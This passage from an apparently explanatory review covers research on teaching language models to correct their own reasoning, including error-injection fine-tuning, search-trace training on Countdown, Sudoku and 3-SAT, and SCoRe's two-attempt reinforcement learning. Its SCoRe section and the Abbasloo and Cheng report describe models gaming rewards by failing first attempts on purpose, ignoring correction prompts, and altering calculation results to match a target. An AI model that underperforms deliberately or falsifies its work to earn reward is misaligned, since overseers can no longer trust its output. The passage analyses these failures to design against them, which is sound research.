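| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 | 9.7 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 | 12.1 |
| STaR, right answers added | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 5.6 |
| Paired SFT | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 | 11.3 |
| Paired SFT, right answers added | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

At best, training led the model to correct 27 problems (5.4%), compared with 23 before any training. With the added examples, the models changed fewer right answers to wrong ones, but the STaR model corrected half as many problems and the paired SFT model corrected none.

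When STaR's training data included only cases where the first attempt was wrong, the model changed more right answers to wrong ones than the untrained model did. One likely reason is that the data had no examples of a right answer being left alone. But the data for paired SFT had none either, and that model made far fewer such changes. Kumar and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The researchers measured how much the models rewrote by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the first attempt into the second, then dividing by the combined length of the two. A value near zero means the second attempt is nearly a copy of the first. The untrained model sometimes rewrote a large part of its answer, while the fine-tuned models mostly made small edits and often made none. Small edits can still make a correct answer wrong, as STaR's right-to-wrong share suggests.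 Paired SFT also edited by different amounts on new problems than on its training problems, so its editing behavior did not fully generalize.

Kumar and colleagues also saw distribution mismatch develop in paired SFT, as the model corrected more of a fixed set of first attempts but fewer of its own. On new problems, it improved only slightly even at correcting the fixed attempts. The model probably didn't correct fewer of its own attempts because its remaining errors were harder. First-attempt accuracy barely changed (52.6% before training and 52.4% after), so training can't have removed many easy errors on balance.

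They found a similar contrast in code. Paired SFT raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's success at repairing programs by PaLM 2 from 47.3% to 59.8%. When the model revised its own programs for HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, the share it changed from wrong to right fell from 7.9% to 4.3%, and the share it changed from right to wrong rose from 4.9% to 6.1%. This evidence is weaker because the PaLM 2 programs came from the benchmark that supplied the training problems, while HumanEval is a different benchmark, and because the drop in repairs is from 13 problems to 7.

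### Injecting errors into correct solutions

If mismatched errors are the problem, imitating the model's errors more closely might fix it. Wu and colleagues borrowed the idea from self-driving cars, where developers had shifted the camera's position during training and taught the system to steer back into its lane. They applied it to multiplying four-digit numbers and to 4 by 4 Sudoku puzzles that can be solved by always filling a cell that has only one possible number.

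One copy each of Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B, Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 1B was fine-tuned on clean solutions. A second copy of each was fine-tuned on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions had one to four errors injected at random steps.

Their example of an injected error comes from multiplying 1,234 by 5,678. After working out the four partial products, the solution adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 96,252. In the ten-thousands column, 8 plus a carried 1 makes 9, with nothing further to carry. The injector looks for columns that add up to 9 or 10 and swaps one total for the other. Here it treats the 9 as a 10, which leaves a 0 in that column and carries a 1, so the sum becomes 106,252. The training text then continues as follows:

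| Part | Text | Does training reward writing it? |
|---|---|---|
| Injected error | 9,872 + 86,380 = 106,252 | No |
| Recognition | Ah! I made a mistake. | Yes |
| Correction | 9,872 + 86,380 = 96,252 | Yes |

The model reads the wrong sum but doesn't learn to produce it, as with the masked wrong starts in retry data. Other injected errors changed one or two digits or added a small random number. For Sudoku, half of the errors broke a rule of the puzzle and half filled a cell whose value wasn't yet forced.

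To check that the injected errors were realistic, Wu and colleagues took 100 multiplication errors from each clean-trained model and generated 10,000 injected errors at the same step. For each of the three models, more than 95% of the real errors exactly matched an injected one. They did not run this check for Sudoku.

They then cut solutions off just after the first error and had the error-trained model continue. The model recognized the error if it announced a mistake in the next step, and corrected it if it then gave the right step. The natural errors came from the clean-trained copy. Continuing from them is close to a test of self-correction, though the error-trained model's own mistakes might be somewhat different.

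On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 recognized 94% of injected errors but only 8% of natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognized 83% of injected errors and 20% of natural ones. Qwen2.5's recognition fell least on multiplication, from 100% of injected errors to 78% of natural ones, but its correction rate fell from 99% to 40%. In a quarter of the cases it failed to correct, it wrote the same wrong result again, often right after writing that it had made a mistake. Neither more random sampling nor extra weight on the correction text during training made much difference.

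Final accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication, and by roughly 10 points on Sudoku for Qwen2.5 and Llama but not for Gemma. Qwen2.5 recognized only 8% of the natural errors made by its clean-trained copy, and repairing that share of its own errors couldn't have added 10 points. Either it recognized its own errors much more often, or the training helped it make fewer.

### Why retry data worked in pretraining

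This failure is puzzling because Ye and colleagues used a very similar method and raised accuracy on their hardest arithmetic problems by more than 10 points.

Model size is the easiest explanation to set aside, because Ye and colleagues' models were roughly a tenth of the size of Wu and colleagues'. A larger model might still cope better with natural errors in multiplication, but the retry-data result didn't depend on model size.

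Ye and colleagues' successful fine-tuning used as many tokens as pretraining, while Wu and colleagues trained for only 10,000 steps of four solutions each. Yet Qwen2.5 had already learned to correct 99% of injected multiplication errors. More of the same examples could hardly improve that figure, and there is no particular reason to expect them to close the gap between injected and natural errors, although nobody has tested this.

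The kind of error probably matters more. The usual iGSM mistake, starting on a quantity too early, comes before any calculation, so the model can recover by choosing another quantity. After getting a sum wrong, the model has to redo the same calculation. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn one internal procedure for calculating a step and another for checking it, without learning to use the check to change the calculation. That would explain the repeated errors.

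It doesn't account for Sudoku, where checking a move is easy but recognition still collapsed. Natural errors depend on context, which may matter here. An injected error usually falls on a step that the model would have got right, so the model could learn to recognize it by noticing that the text differs from what it would have written. That shortcut fails on natural errors, because they are what the model would have written. Wu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to this kind of mismatch.

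Their coverage figure is compatible with this, because an injector can produce nearly every real error and still seldom show one where the model would make it. In a seven-step multiplication where the model would make one particular error, an injected error lands on that step about 7% of the time, since only 20% of the training solutions contain errors, at an average of 2.5 each. Even if the injected error matches the model's own in 15% of those cases, which Wu and colleagues give as a fairly high match, about 1% of such solutions show the model its own error where it would occur.

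The two groups also measured different things. Ye and colleagues didn't count repairs, so their gain may have come partly from better first choices, which don't require a model to recognize its own mistakes. Their probe also did much worse on the model's own first mistakes than overall, a milder version of the gap that Wu and colleagues found. Cutting off a retry-trained model's solutions just after its own errors, as Wu and colleagues did with their models, would show how many of those errors it can repair.

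### Corrections built from a model's own failures

The obvious remedy is to use the model's own errors instead of planting them. Wu and colleagues didn't do this, because they wanted to avoid reinforcement learning, and they noted that it would also require an efficient and accurate way to check the model's work. They also asked language models to write realistic errors, but the models often stated that they were making a mistake or wrote implausible ones.

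*Reflective Recovery* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) avoids step-by-step checking. The model writes eight solutions to each of about 3,000 mathematics problems, and a program picks out those with wrong answers. The program cuts each failed solution off halfway, has the model write five new continuations, and keeps the ones that reach the right answer. The model then trains only on these continuations, with the problem and the first half of the failed solution as input.

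Chen and colleagues compared this with training on the same number of ordinary correct solutions. The table shows accuracy in percent for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B, a model that already writes long chains of thought.

| Benchmark | Before | Correct solutions | Reflective Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 53.0 | 54.3 | 56.7 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 30.0 | 34.7 | 37.5 |
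| Minerva (university science and mathematics) | 37.6 | 46.7 | 47.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 34.4 | 35.0 | 36.5 |

Reflective Recovery did better on all four, but on Minerva, training on correct solutions produced most of the same improvement. The difference from that baseline doesn't necessarily come from learning to repair errors. The problems the model fails are harder on average, so the recovery set probably contains harder problems than the set of correct solutions. STaR's hints also added harder problems to its training set.

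Chen and colleagues don't check whether the first half of a failed solution contains an error. If the model went wrong in the second half, the training example is a correct solution with no error to repair. Cutting at three quarters should include more errors, but it beat cutting at half on only one of seven benchmarks and did worse on five. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model often can't recover after a late cut. The result may also be explained by much of the benefit coming from practice at finishing hard problems.

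They report that their method, Reflective Recovery, keeps improving with more data, while the baseline, training on correct solutions, stops improving. On AIME 2025, going from 8,000 to 10,000 examples lowered the baseline's score from 35.3% to 30.0%, but it also lowered Reflective Recovery's from 40.0% to 33.3% when the method used only its first round of data. They gave only Reflective Recovery a second round, built from attempts that had failed to recover in the first, and with it the method reached 43.3% at 10,000 examples.

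The paper's evidence for self-correction is a count of phrases. On AIME 2024, the trained model wrote "I was wrong" 88 times, compared with 60 for the baseline, and "reconsider" 66 times, compared with 29. Revisions that fix no errors would also raise these counts. The researchers could have measured repair with materials they already had, by giving both models partial solutions with a known error and counting how many each model went on to solve correctly.

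Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, did count repairs. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 3B with a combination of RLVR and fine-tuning on its own failed programs. Each fine-tuning example contained a failed program and its error message, followed by a program that passed the tests. The passing program was either another of the model's attempts or the benchmark's reference solution, so, as in paired SFT, it wasn't a revision of the failed one.

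Before training, the model repaired 4 of 34 failing programs, and after six rounds it repaired 3 of 36. Its success rate on the training problems rose from 59% after the first round to 70% after the last, while its accuracy on HumanEval fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. Batjargal and Tomuro can't conclude that the training damaged the model's ability to repair code, because this was a single run with very few failing programs. But they found no sign of improvement, even though the model could see the error messages, which made the task easier than intrinsic self-correction.

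## Training on records of search

Programs that solve puzzles by trial and error can generate as many mistakes as needed, along with the steps that recover from them, so they are a natural source of training data when written corrections are scarce. A search trace is the record of one search, including dead ends and returns to earlier points. A model trained on search traces learns to carry out a search in its own text, without a separate program to track its position.

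### How a search becomes text

Most of this research uses Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division to reach a target, using each number once. The state of the game is the set of numbers still available. Each move replaces two of them with the result of combining them, until one is left. Even with four starting numbers, there are 1,152 possible sequences of moves.

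*Stream of Search (SoS)* (Gandhi, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used a fixed text format for these searches. The text includes the current numbers and the target, each move the program tries, each comparison of a result with the target, and each return to an earlier state. It leaves out how the program estimates which states are promising, so the model has to learn that itself.

The order of the moves depends on the program. Depth-first search follows one sequence of moves to its end and, if that fails, goes back to the most recent state with untried moves. Breadth-first search writes down the results of all the possible first moves and keeps the best few before trying second moves.

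*A Measure-Theoretic Analysis of Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) includes a depth-first search that is small enough to follow. The target is 10 and the numbers are 2, 3 and 5. In plain words, the trace goes like this:

> Try 2 × 5 = 10, leaving 3 and 10.
> Try 3 + 10 = 13. Not 10.
> Return to 3 and 10. Try 10 − 3 = 7. Not 10.
> Return to 2, 3 and 5. Try 2 × 3 = 6, leaving 5 and 6.
> Try 5 + 6 = 11. Not 10.
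> Return to 5 and 6. Try 6 − 5 = 1. Not 10.
> Return to 2, 3 and 5. Try 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5.
> Try 5 + 5 = 10. Goal reached.

The clean solution keeps only the two moves that worked:

> 2 + 3 = 5, leaving 5 and 5.
> 5 + 5 = 10. Goal reached.

The first move in the trace gives 10, but it doesn't count because the 3 is still unused. The program never tries 3 × 10, because it discards any state whose numbers have a sum more than 10 away from the target. Every calculation in the trace is correct. The dead ends are legal moves that didn't help, unlike the planted mistakes in retry data.

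### Messy searches and clean solutions

Gandhi and colleagues used 12 simple search programs to generate traces for 500,000 four-number puzzles. The programs combined depth-first search and five widths of breadth-first search with two rules of thumb for judging states. Only 57% of the traces reached the target. The researchers trained a 250-million-parameter model from scratch on these traces, and another on clean solutions to all 500,000 puzzles.

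The model trained on traces solved 51.3% of new puzzles and the one trained on clean solutions solved 25.7%, even though the traces contained only slightly more than half as many solved puzzles. Both models trained for the same number of steps, but traces are much longer than solutions, so the search model trained on more text and wrote far more for each puzzle. It explored 75 states on average when it succeeded, while the other model made a single attempt. The experiment shows that a model can learn to search in writing and that searching solves more puzzles than a single attempt, but not that a long search is the best use of the extra computation.

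Gandhi and colleagues then trained the search model further on its own traces. One method was STaR, and the other was advantage-induced policy alignment (APA), a form of reinforcement learning that here rewarded traces for being correct and short.

| Training | Puzzles solved (%) | States explored when successful | Arithmetic errors per trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search traces | 51.3 | 75.0 | 2.25 |
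| Search traces, then STaR | 55.6 | 66.2 | 1.93 |
| Search traces, then APA | 56.5 | 64.7 | 0.67 |

The models also solved about 36% of a sample of puzzles that had no solution in the training traces, though another of the 12 programs might have solved many of these. They solved about 4% of the puzzles that none of the 12 programs solved.

### One long search or many separate tries

A model could spend the same computation on several independent answers instead of one long search. Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025), in *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, compared the two. They trained one small model on depth-first traces and another on only the solutions from those traces. The first wrote a single trace of up to 4,096 tokens. The second wrote many short answers, and a puzzle counted as solved if any was right.

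They matched the two by the number of arithmetic operations needed to produce the text, rather than the number of tokens. These measures differ because each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation for attention grows with the square of the length. By their formula, one 4,096-token trace from their 17-million-parameter model takes about as much computation as 11 answers of 512 tokens, although it is only eight times as long as one answer.

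Separate tries did better than backtracking on Countdown but worse on hard Sudoku puzzles. The Countdown result depends on having a perfect checker to pick out a right answer. When Qin and colleagues instead took the most common answer, accuracy stayed close to that of a single try. The comparison is therefore less favorable to separate tries when a model has to judge its own work.

One of the two reasons Qin and colleagues give for backtracking's poor results on Countdown is that the model had learned one particular way to search, along with its weaknesses. The model made many wrong turns on the puzzles where the depth-first program had made many, while the model trained on clean solutions solved most of its puzzles within ten tries. The program had solved only 57% of the training puzzles. Enlarging the backtracking model from 3 million to 144 million parameters didn't help. Training on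 a mixture of 32 search strategies raised accuracy, but not above that of separate tries.

The other reason is that training on the traces led the model to write out steps it could have done internally. When Qin and colleagues left the last step of each search out of the training traces, the model solved 124 of 200 test puzzles, up from 102 and about the same as with separate tries. It solved 41 puzzles that the original model had missed but failed on 19 that the original had solved.

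They attribute the opposite result on Sudoku to the depth of the search. A Countdown game ends after three moves, but a hard Sudoku has 50 to 60 cells to fill, and an independent attempt has to get all of them right. To test this, they joined two Countdown puzzles to make the search deeper, and the advantage of independent attempts shrank and sometimes reversed. Filling in ten more Sudoku cells in advance reduced the advantage of backtracking for the larger of two models but had no clear effect for the smaller one. Depth is probably not the only reason, because the program that wrote the Sudoku model's training traces was also better, solving 98% of the puzzles.

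Qin and colleagues then trained both models further on the same Countdown puzzles with GRPO, an RLVR method that compares several answers to the same problem. The backtracking model went from solving about half of the test puzzles to nearly 70%, well above the 57% solved by the search program it had learned from, and the set of puzzles it solved overlapped less with the program's. The other model solved a little over 40% on its first try, but its answers became so alike that extra tries added little. Before GRPO, it could already solve all of those first-try puzzles within 64 tries.

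### What to learn before reinforcement learning

Clean solutions don't show a model how to backtrack, which is one reason to train on records of search before reinforcement learning. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) shows this mathematically for a very simple model that walks through a graph, choosing each step based only on the one before.

Their graph has *W* branches, and the target is at the end of one of them. Each branch passes through *K* sections in which *L* parallel edges join the same two points. A model that reaches the wrong end has to walk back through all *K* sections. After crossing each section backward, it chooses at random between one edge that continues toward the start and *L* edges that lead forward again. Clean solutions include no backward steps, so SFT on them doesn't change these odds. The expected time to reach the target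 then grows in proportion to

*W × Lᴷ*

With five parallel edges and three sections, *Lᴷ* is 125. RLVR with a penalty for long walks teaches the model to keep backtracking once it starts, and the time then grows only in proportion to *W × K*. A new model trained on the RLVR model's walks becomes just as fast. In this setting, a model can learn a skill from records of search that it can't learn from records of solutions. However, the proof applies to a table of step-by-step probabilities, and real language models can use much more than their last step.

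Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, tested how much backtracking the training data should contain. They fine-tuned models on artificial traces with a fixed number of backtracks. In each backtrack, the trace enters a wrong branch, returns to the last good decision and continues correctly. They then trained every model by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. The tasks included Countdown, Sudoku and ARC-1D, a task in which the model has to infer from examples how a row of numbers changes.

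| Puzzle | Backtracks per example | Qwen2.5 3B (%) | Qwen2.5 7B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-1D | 0 | 90.1 | 94.1 | 91.5 |
| | 1 | 86.9 | 92.1 | 85.3 |
| | 2 | 86.1 | 89.3 | 87.2 |
| | 3 | 84.8 | 91.4 | 82.6 |
| Countdown | 0 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 37.6 |
| | 1 | 69.7 | 59.4 | 63.0 |
| | 2 | 60.8 | 57.7 | 48.2 |
| | 3 | 32.4 | 31.4 | 44.4 |
| Sudoku | 0 | 14.4 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| | 1 | 0.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 |
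| | 5 | 28.9 | 32.1 | 25.2 |
| | 10 | 0.0 | 28.0 | 26.9 |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder puzzles need more backtracks. The evidence is strongest for Countdown, where one backtrack was best for all three models and for the newer Qwen3.5 2B. On Sudoku, Qwen2.5 3B scored 28.9% with five backtracks and 0% with one or ten. Swings that large suggest unstable training, so the best number for Sudoku is uncertain. Three puzzles are also too few to support a general rule about difficulty.

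Training on clean solutions first could even do harm. Qwen2.5 3B reached 47.9% on Countdown with reinforcement learning alone, but scored 9 points lower when it trained on clean solutions first. The number of backtracks in the examples doesn't seem to limit how much the model searches later. The 3B model that started from examples with one backtrack wrote about 800 tokens per Countdown puzzle, several times the length of a typical example, so reinforcement learning probably multiplied the retries.

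In a separate experiment, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned models on reasoning that had led to wrong answers. On most tasks, reinforcement learning then worked about as well as it did after fine-tuning on reasoning that had led to right answers. When they instead paired each reasoning trace with the wrong puzzle, reinforcement learning hardly worked at all. Fine-tuning seems to supply a way of working that reinforcement learning can improve, as long as the reasoning is about the problem in the prompt.

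### Dependence on the path taken

As a search goes on, its trace grows, and the model reads the whole path along with the current state. But the choice to continue or go back should depend only on the current state. In the worked puzzle, 5 and 6 are a dead end no matter what the program tried before reaching them.

Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* that the path influences the decision anyway. They trained small models on records of a program solving 3-SAT, a form of Boolean satisfiability with three variables in each clause. At each step, the program works out the consequences of the choices so far and writes down the state, including any contradiction. The model then sets another variable or goes back.

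The researchers collected 28,420 pairs of situations with the same state but different paths. An ordinary model chose the same action in only 71% of the pairs, an effect the researchers call history entanglement. Next-token training rewards a model for using anything that helps predict the next token, and in these records the path often helps, even though it is irrelevant to the right decision.

Their remedy is selective state attention, a fixed mask that lets the model read the problem and the current state, but no earlier decisions, while it makes a decision. If the position numbers also restart with each state, identical states must lead to identical choices, so the 100% agreement they measured follows from the design. The mask needs no new data or parameters. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved when the text included all earlier decisions and when it included only the problem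 and the current state.

| Model | History included (%) | History removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 16.5 | 4.8 |
| Masked attention | 28.9 | 93.4 |
| Ordinary attention, trained on 100,000 single states | not tested | 93.0 |

The contrast between 4.8% and 93.4% exaggerates the problem somewhat, because the ordinary model had always seen a history in training and might do badly without one for that reason alone. The matched pairs are better evidence, since both situations in a pair had a history. The masked model scored low when the history was included, which Phua and colleagues attribute to position numbers beyond the range it had seen in training. With simpler remedies, such as hiding earlier decisions at random during training or showing only the last three, ordinary models still scored below 5% without the history.

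The mask works only if each state is written out in full, including the alternatives already tried. Otherwise the model has to gather facts from across the trace. If it retrieves each of *k* facts correctly with probability *r*, it gets all of them right with probability *rᵏ*. At 99% per fact, it would get all 64 of 64 facts right only about half the time.

Phua and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same weakness, but they tested only models of about 6 million parameters. They suggest clearing a language model's context at each step and giving it a new description of the current state. That would be harder in an ordinary chain of thought, which has no agreed definition of the state. Even in 3-SAT, the model only had to react to a contradiction that the program had already written down. Attempts to teach it to recognize dead ends earlier did not help.

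### Dead ends and unplanned mistakes

Returning from a dead end is a different skill from noticing an unplanned error. A search program is designed for most of its moves to fail, and it compares two numbers to determine when to go back. The program never makes arithmetic errors, so nothing in its trace marks one. If a model that faithfully imitates the program writes 10 − 3 = 8, it would compare 8 with the target and continue.

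Search can still make up for such an error when the wrong result misses the target, because the model then tries something else and may find a valid solution without detecting the mistake. If the wrong result happens to equal the target, the model stops and reports success.

The evidence that models can learn to imitate search is much stronger than the evidence that they learn to notice errors. Gandhi and colleagues' model came close to the average accuracy of the programs it learned from, and it jumped to a nonexistent state less than once per 100 traces. *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trained small models to approximate several search strategies. It also improved Qwen3 8B by fine-tuning it on search records, in a setting where the model had done no better than picking the next state at random. *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues,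 2024) found that small models had more trouble learning to search as graphs grew, and that adding parameters didn't help. Writing out a depth-first search made the task easier to learn, but the models still struggled with larger graphs.

There is much less evidence that these models notice their own errors. Gandhi and colleagues found more than two arithmetic errors per trace before further training, but didn't count how many the model retracted. APA cut these errors by 70%, but that doesn't show that the model repaired more of them. Cai and colleagues used examples closer to real mistakes. They had a stronger model add one error, an acknowledgment and a recovery to each solution in a set of MATH problems. A 0.5-billion-parameter model first trained on these solutions scored 25.7% after further training, compared with 20.8% when it was first trained on clean solutions. Cai and colleagues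 didn't count repairs either, and Wu and colleagues' error-injection experiments give reason to doubt that repairs caused the gain.

An output from one of Cai and colleagues' models shows that a model can backtrack without correcting its mistake. The case is extreme because the model was trained on traces paired with the wrong puzzles. It calculated 951 − 48 as 885 instead of 903, wrote that this didn't lead to the solution, and went back two steps without mentioning the wrong subtraction. It then reached 933, wrote that this matched the problem, and gave a final answer that doesn't equal 933.

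*Step Back to Leap Forward* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on mistakes as well as dead ends. Half of the Countdown examples were clean solutions. The others contained the start of a correct solution, a wrong step and a special token meaning "backtrack". A fifth of the wrong steps were legal moves that led nowhere, two-fifths were false calculations, and two-fifths used numbers that weren't available. As with masked retry data, the model didn't learn to write the wrong steps.

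To answer a problem, their method samples several answers and sets aside those in which the model wrote the backtrack token. It can then remove the last step from some of these, let the model continue from there, and add the results to the other candidates. Finally, it picks the answer the model gives the highest average probability per token. The table gives accuracy on new sets of numbers with targets that had appeared in training.

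| Training and use | Llama 3.2 1B (%) | Llama 3.2 3B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean solutions, one answer | 28.6 | 34.0 |
| Backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9 | 27.6 |
| Backtracking examples, 32 samples, no stepping back | 70.7 | 60.2 |
| Backtracking examples, 32 samples, one round of stepping back | 73.5 | 64.1 |

When the models gave a single answer, the training alone didn't improve the smaller model and made the larger one worse. Almost all of the improvement came from sampling many answers and discarding some, while going back and trying again added only 3 to 4 points. Yang and colleagues argue that the backtrack token works as a built-in check on answers. That would mean the model can detect errors, but they don't report how often the token followed an actual mistake. They also didn't sample 32 answers from the model trained on clean solutions and choose among them in the same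 way, so it is unclear how much the token contributed.

Their best score is higher than the 57.5% they list for Stream of Search and the 69.0% they list for a guided version. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) describes the guided version, which takes a model's own search, replaces one of its states with a step from the known solution, and has the model continue from there. This keeps more of the training text on-policy than a program's traces do. The scores come from different models and amounts of sampling, so they don't show which training data is better.

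Allowing more search also produced more false calculations. As Yang and colleagues increased the number of samples and retries, fewer of the wrong answers missed the target, but more contained a false calculation. They found that the model was altering the result of its last calculation to get closer to the target. Comparing the final number with the target can't catch this, because the comparison uses the number the model wrote. Checking the arithmetic would require a separate step.

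In a last experiment, the model was fine-tuned on the correct solutions found by search. After one round, its accuracy on a single attempt rose by about 40 percentage points, almost matching that of the full search. The model could therefore get most of the benefit of search in its first answer, without making errors and then retracting them.

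## Reinforcement learning over two attempts

A model's mistakes change as it trains, so a fixed set of written corrections stops matching them. Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on mistakes it has just made. Kumar and colleagues built SCoRe on this idea. The model attempts a problem, receives a prompt that begins "There might be an error in the solution above", and attempts the problem again. A program scores both answers during training, but the scores never appear in the model's input, and the prompt is the same whether the first answer was right or wrong.

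SCoRe uses REINFORCE, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a problem. Training makes an answer more likely if its reward is above the average of the others, and less likely if it is below. SCoRe also applies a KL penalty.

### Why the plain version collapses

Kumar and colleagues first tried rewarding only the second attempt. They expected it to improve more than the first, since the reward didn't train the first attempt directly. Instead, both improved and the gap between them didn't grow. The model also became less likely to change its answer when prompted to look again.

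The same weights produce both attempts, so learning to solve a problem better on the second attempt usually improves the first attempt too. Once the first answer is right, repeating it earns the full reward. A model can therefore do equally well on the training problems by learning to repair its answers or by learning to answer correctly at once and change nothing. Only learning to repair answers gives it a way to correct mistakes on new problems. Kumar described the outcome in VentureBeat's *DeepMind's SCoRe shows LLMs can use their internal knowledge*, saying the model "learned to simply ignore the instruction to self-correct".

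Copying the first answer is also much easier to learn than finding errors. On MATH, Gemini 1.5 Flash could have raised its second-attempt accuracy by 11.2 points by copying its first answers. To gain as much from repairs alone, it would have had to turn wrong answers into right ones on 15.8% of problems instead of 4.6%.

Rewarding both attempts equally doesn't solve the problem, because a model that is right twice gets a total reward of 2, while a model that corrects a wrong answer gets only 1.

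Repetition probably makes this worse. The model was trained on about 12,000 MATH problems for 3,000 steps with a batch size of 512, so it was trained on each problem many times and could memorize how to solve it. Kumar and colleagues compare this memorization to a known problem in meta-learning, where a model can memorize the answers to its training tasks instead of learning how to use new examples.

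### Stage I: improving only the second attempt

SCoRe's remedy has two stages. The first maximizes the average of

*r₂ − β₂ × KL(first attempt)*

where *r₂* is 1 if the second answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The KL term measures how far the model's first attempts have moved from those of the base model. Its weight, *β₂*, is 0.1 for mathematics and 0.25 for code. A much weaker KL penalty, with a weight of 0.01, applies to everything the model writes.

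This stage holds the first attempt back, even though improving it should also improve the second, so that the model can't simply give a better first answer and repeat it. The model keeps making roughly its original mistakes at the first attempt, so it can increase its reward only by writing something better at the second. Kumar and colleagues found that the two attempts stayed distinct during this stage, whereas in plain training the model soon stopped changing most of its answers.

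However, the Stage I objective does not require the model to find its error. The model would earn the same reward if it ignored its first attempt and solved the problem again more carefully.

### Stage II: a bonus for progress

The second stage starts from the Stage I model and trains both attempts. It maximizes the average of

*r₁ + r₂ + α × (r₂ − r₁) − β₁ × KL*

Here *r₁* is the reward for the first answer, and the KL penalty covers both attempts with a weight *β₁* of 0.01. The term with *α* is a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a fine for the reverse. Kumar and colleagues set *α* to 10 for both mathematics and code, which gives these rewards before the KL penalty:

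| First attempt | Second attempt | *r₁* | *r₂* | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | 0 | −10 | −9 |

In some runs, they also added stored first attempts by the base model, which gave the model more mistakes to practice on.

### The incentive to fail first

Two correct answers earn a total reward of 2, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11. If training credited that total to everything the model wrote, a model that could already solve a problem would earn more by getting it wrong on purpose the first time. The KL penalty would hardly prevent this. At a weight of 0.01, the gain of 9 outweighs any divergence below 900, and a model would need far less divergence than that to start making deliberate mistakes.

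SCoRe avoids this by crediting each attempt separately. The text of the first attempt gets credit only for *r₁*, so a deliberate mistake earns 0 instead of 1. The bonus applies only to the text of the second attempt, when the model can no longer change the first.

This separation also changes what the bonus does. The second attempt's reward, *r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)*, equals

*(1 + α) × r₂ − α × r₁*

With *α* at 10, a right second answer always earns 11 more than a wrong one. The reward is 11 or 0 after a wrong first answer, and 1 or −10 after a right one. The second attempt can't affect the part of the reward that depends on *r₁*, so that part cancels out on average in REINFORCE. Over many samples, the bonus therefore pushes the model in the same direction as multiplying the second attempt's reward by 11, which makes that attempt count for more relative to the first attempt and the KL penalty.

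The bonus still makes a difference within any one batch. Without the part that depends on *r₁*, a right answer that stays right would get a reward of 11, the same as a wrong answer that is corrected. With that part, the answer that stays right gets 1. The largest rewards and penalties then go to answers that change between right and wrong, as Kumar and colleagues intended.

The incentive to fail would return if the first attempt were credited with part of the second attempt's reward. A discount factor, *γ*, sets how much of that reward counts toward the first attempt, and SCoRe sets it to 0. With a higher *γ*, a first attempt followed by a right second answer would earn *1 + γ* if it was right and *γ(1 + α)* if it was wrong, so a wrong first attempt would earn more whenever *α × γ* is greater than 1. Kumar and colleagues tested a *γ* of 0.8 with an *α* of only 1, just below that threshold,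 and training collapsed as it had in the plain version. With the same *γ* and an *α* of 10, a wrong first attempt would have earned 8.8 and a right one 1.8.

Even with separate credit, the bonus could still favor worse first attempts through the choice of checkpoint. Kumar and colleagues chose the checkpoints with the highest training reward for their final models. If that reward included the bonus, the choice would have favored checkpoints that failed more often at first and then recovered. The test results show no large effect of this kind. First-attempt accuracy rose by 7.4 points on MATH and fell by 1.3 points on HumanEval, or two problems out of 164.

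Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) report this exploit in a related method. In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, a model answers a question, argues against its own answer, judges the argument and answers again. They warn that the model could make its first answer worse so that there is always something to correct, which "has been observed in this codebase". Their method treats the first and final answers as a single unit, so the first answer gets credit for what follows. Their reward also doubles the credit for a right final answer when both the first answer and the argument against it were wrong. With the weights they report, a late recovery earns only as much as being right twice.

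Abbasloo and Cheng checked that their training didn't lower first-answer accuracy. It rose in all their trained models, including versions of Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B that they trained with SCoRe. That rules out widespread deliberate failure, but a model could still occasionally fail on purpose while improving overall.

Separate credit also helped in *PAG* (2025), where a model judges its first answer and revises it only if it decides the answer is wrong. In the paper's experiments, optimizing each turn separately kept the model's judgments from collapsing.

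### Results on mathematics and code

Kumar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and tested it on 500 other problems from the same collection. For code, they trained Gemini 1.0 Pro on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, and tested it on HumanEval. All figures in the table are percentages except the net gain, which is in percentage points. The fix and harm rates are calculated from the underlying problem counts.

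| | MATH, before | MATH, SCoRe | HumanEval, before | HumanEval, SCoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 52.6 | 60.0 | 53.7 | 52.4 |
| Second attempt | 41.4 | 64.4 | 56.7 | 64.6 |
| Net gain | −11.2 | +4.4 | +3.0 | +12.2 |
| Wrong to right | 4.6 | 5.8 | 7.9 | 15.2 |
| Right to wrong | 15.8 | 1.4 | 4.9 | 3.0 |
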